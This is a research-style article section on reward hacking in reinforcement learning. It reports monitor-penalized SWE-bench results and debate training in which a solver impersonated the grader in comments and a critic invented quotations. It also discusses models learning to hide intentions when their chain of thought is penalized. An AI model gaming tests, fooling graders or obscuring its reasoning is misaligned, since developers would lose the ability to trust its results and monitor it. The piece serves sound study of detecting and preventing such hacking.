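| Benchmark | Clean solutions | Hacked solutions | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
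| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Here, a hacked solution is one that passes the tests and triggers the monitor, and a clean solution is one that passes without triggering it. The last column is their sum. The same monitor was used both to penalize the agent and to measure hacking, so the number of hacked solutions would fall whether the agent stopped taking shortcuts or switched to ones the monitor missed.

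Without monitoring, 62% of attempts avoided the listed patterns, and 65% of those passed. With monitoring, almost 99% avoided them, and 61% of those passed. Clean solutions therefore rose because more attempts counted as clean, not because clean attempts succeeded more often. One would still expect this if the agent began to honestly solve some tasks on which it had previously taken a shortcut. The 40.22% figure for the unmonitored agent understates what it could do, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even on tasks the agent could have solved without help.

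The fall in total passes also suggests that the agent had been using some shortcuts on tasks it couldn't solve. To measure the real gain, the team could run both agents in an environment where the official fixes are unreachable and compare their ordinary pass rates. A second monitor that was never used to penalize the agent would also help.

### Debate with a fixed grader

A monitor checks for known patterns, while in debate a trained critic looks for anything wrong with the solution and reports it to the grader. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Google DeepMind, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a grader supplies the reward.

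One policy, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to play both solver and critic. The solver wrote an answer to a mathematics problem, and the critic argued that it was wrong. The grader, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received no training. It read both and gave eight verdicts per solution on whether the final answer was correct. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Reference answers served only as a held-out check, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

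| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The gain of 2.1 points is 45% of the gap between the grader alone and the reference answers, but debate's effect after the peak matters more. With the grader alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the verdicts tracked correctness less and less well, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the verdicts remained about as informative. This is valuable because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

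The solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the grader's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps.

The critic can exploit the grader too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew long, and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but leave less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader by removing its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved both the verdicts and accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that critics will learn to exploit graders by default unless the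 rules prevent it. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic misled the grader with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists such exploitation as an open problem.

Two simpler designs did worse than the grader alone. When the grader compared pairs of solutions, hacking began sooner. When the solver had to use short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

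Another option is to train the grader. In a side experiment, the policy learned to classify solutions accurately when reference answers supplied the reward, but it progressed slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the fixed grader of the truth. However, developers lack reference answers for the tasks that most need a grader.

Debate also takes more compute to train. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. All the problems had short answers that a program could check, so the results may not carry over to essays or large programs.

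### Does every fixed reward fail?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as policies become more capable. The team's training curves give this some support, since without the monitor the pass rate could keep rising while clean solutions fell sharply late in the run. Debate gives it more support, since preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the grader alone.

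The claim is still too general. Egashira and colleagues' accurate arithmetic checker, Helff and colleagues' renamed puzzles and even Zhang's leaky tests stayed the same throughout training, with no measured growth in exploitation. The tasks were narrow and the models mostly small, but the results show that a fixed reward can keep working when the goal is precise and the policy can't reach the checker.

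A fixed reward can also stop being useful because every solution passes. If those solutions are correct, the policy has learned the task, and the developer needs harder problems rather than a better checker.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of all other programs. The theorem applies equally to a checker that is regularly updated, so it isn't a reason to update the checker. A developer also needs correct verdicts only on the programs that the policy writes, rather than on all programs.

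The claim is more plausible for open-ended tasks and agents with wide access. But the Qwen experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor. A third run with the original list of patterns frozen would show how much the updates contributed.

### Reward or evidence

Each of these checks can serve as a reward or as evidence about the policy, but using it as a reward makes it weaker evidence. Suppose a developer holds back 20 tests and finds that a fifth of the otherwise passing programs fail them. Adding those tests to the reward will probably lower that share. But training then rewards the policy for passing these 20 tests in particular, so passing them is weaker evidence that a program handles cases no test covers.

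Penalizing outputs based on a model's internal activations may still be worth doing. Wu and Tang's small models had learned to replace the function that ran the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that lowering the advantage of outputs whose activations pointed in the "shortcut" direction cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. That rise is better evidence than a fall in the shortcut signal would have been, because the correctness score didn't depend on that signal.

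The trade-off is sharpest for a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Baker and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalizing bad intentions in this reasoning can teach the model to hide them. OpenAI aims to keep its graders from scoring the reasoning during training, but it has not always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases where graders could see the reasoning of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

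A check can become unreliable even if it is kept out of the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning graders also fooled the separate grader that measured their quality, presumably because the two graders shared weaknesses. A held-out check should therefore be a different kind of check from the training checker, such as human review when the training checker is a language model. A developer who repeatedly picks the training run with the best held-out score is also optimizing for that score, though more weakly than training would. In Moya and colleagues' audit correction, the audited labels steer the updates, so they can't also serve as an independent test of the result.

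Whenever a held-out check reveals a serious problem, the developer can move that check into the reward, but then needs a new held-out check to replace it.

### Choosing a design

The designs for regressional and extremal effects come from the earlier discussion of stronger and renewed tests. If a run shows several effects at once, the developer may need designs from more than one row.

| Effect | Design | Main cost | Sign of the wrong remedy |
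|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Rerun flaky checks, cover missing cases, combine checkers that make different errors | More computation and more rejected correct solutions | More reruns or similar tests leave the wrong share of passes unchanged |
| Extremal | Write new tests from the current policy's solutions, or stop when held-out correctness levels off | Repeated audits during training, or gains lost by stopping early | The new tests catch the base policy's mistakes but not the trained policy's |
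| Causal | Reward behaviour, use linters as gates, vary surface features | Slower checks and a separate variation for each suspected feature | Each added rule raises the score but not held-out correctness |
| Adversarial | Separate solver and checker, keep a held-out check, review how the model reached the solution | Isolated environments, false alarms, and fresh checks when old ones join the reward | The exploit returns in another form, or the monitor's alarms stop without any gain in an independent check |
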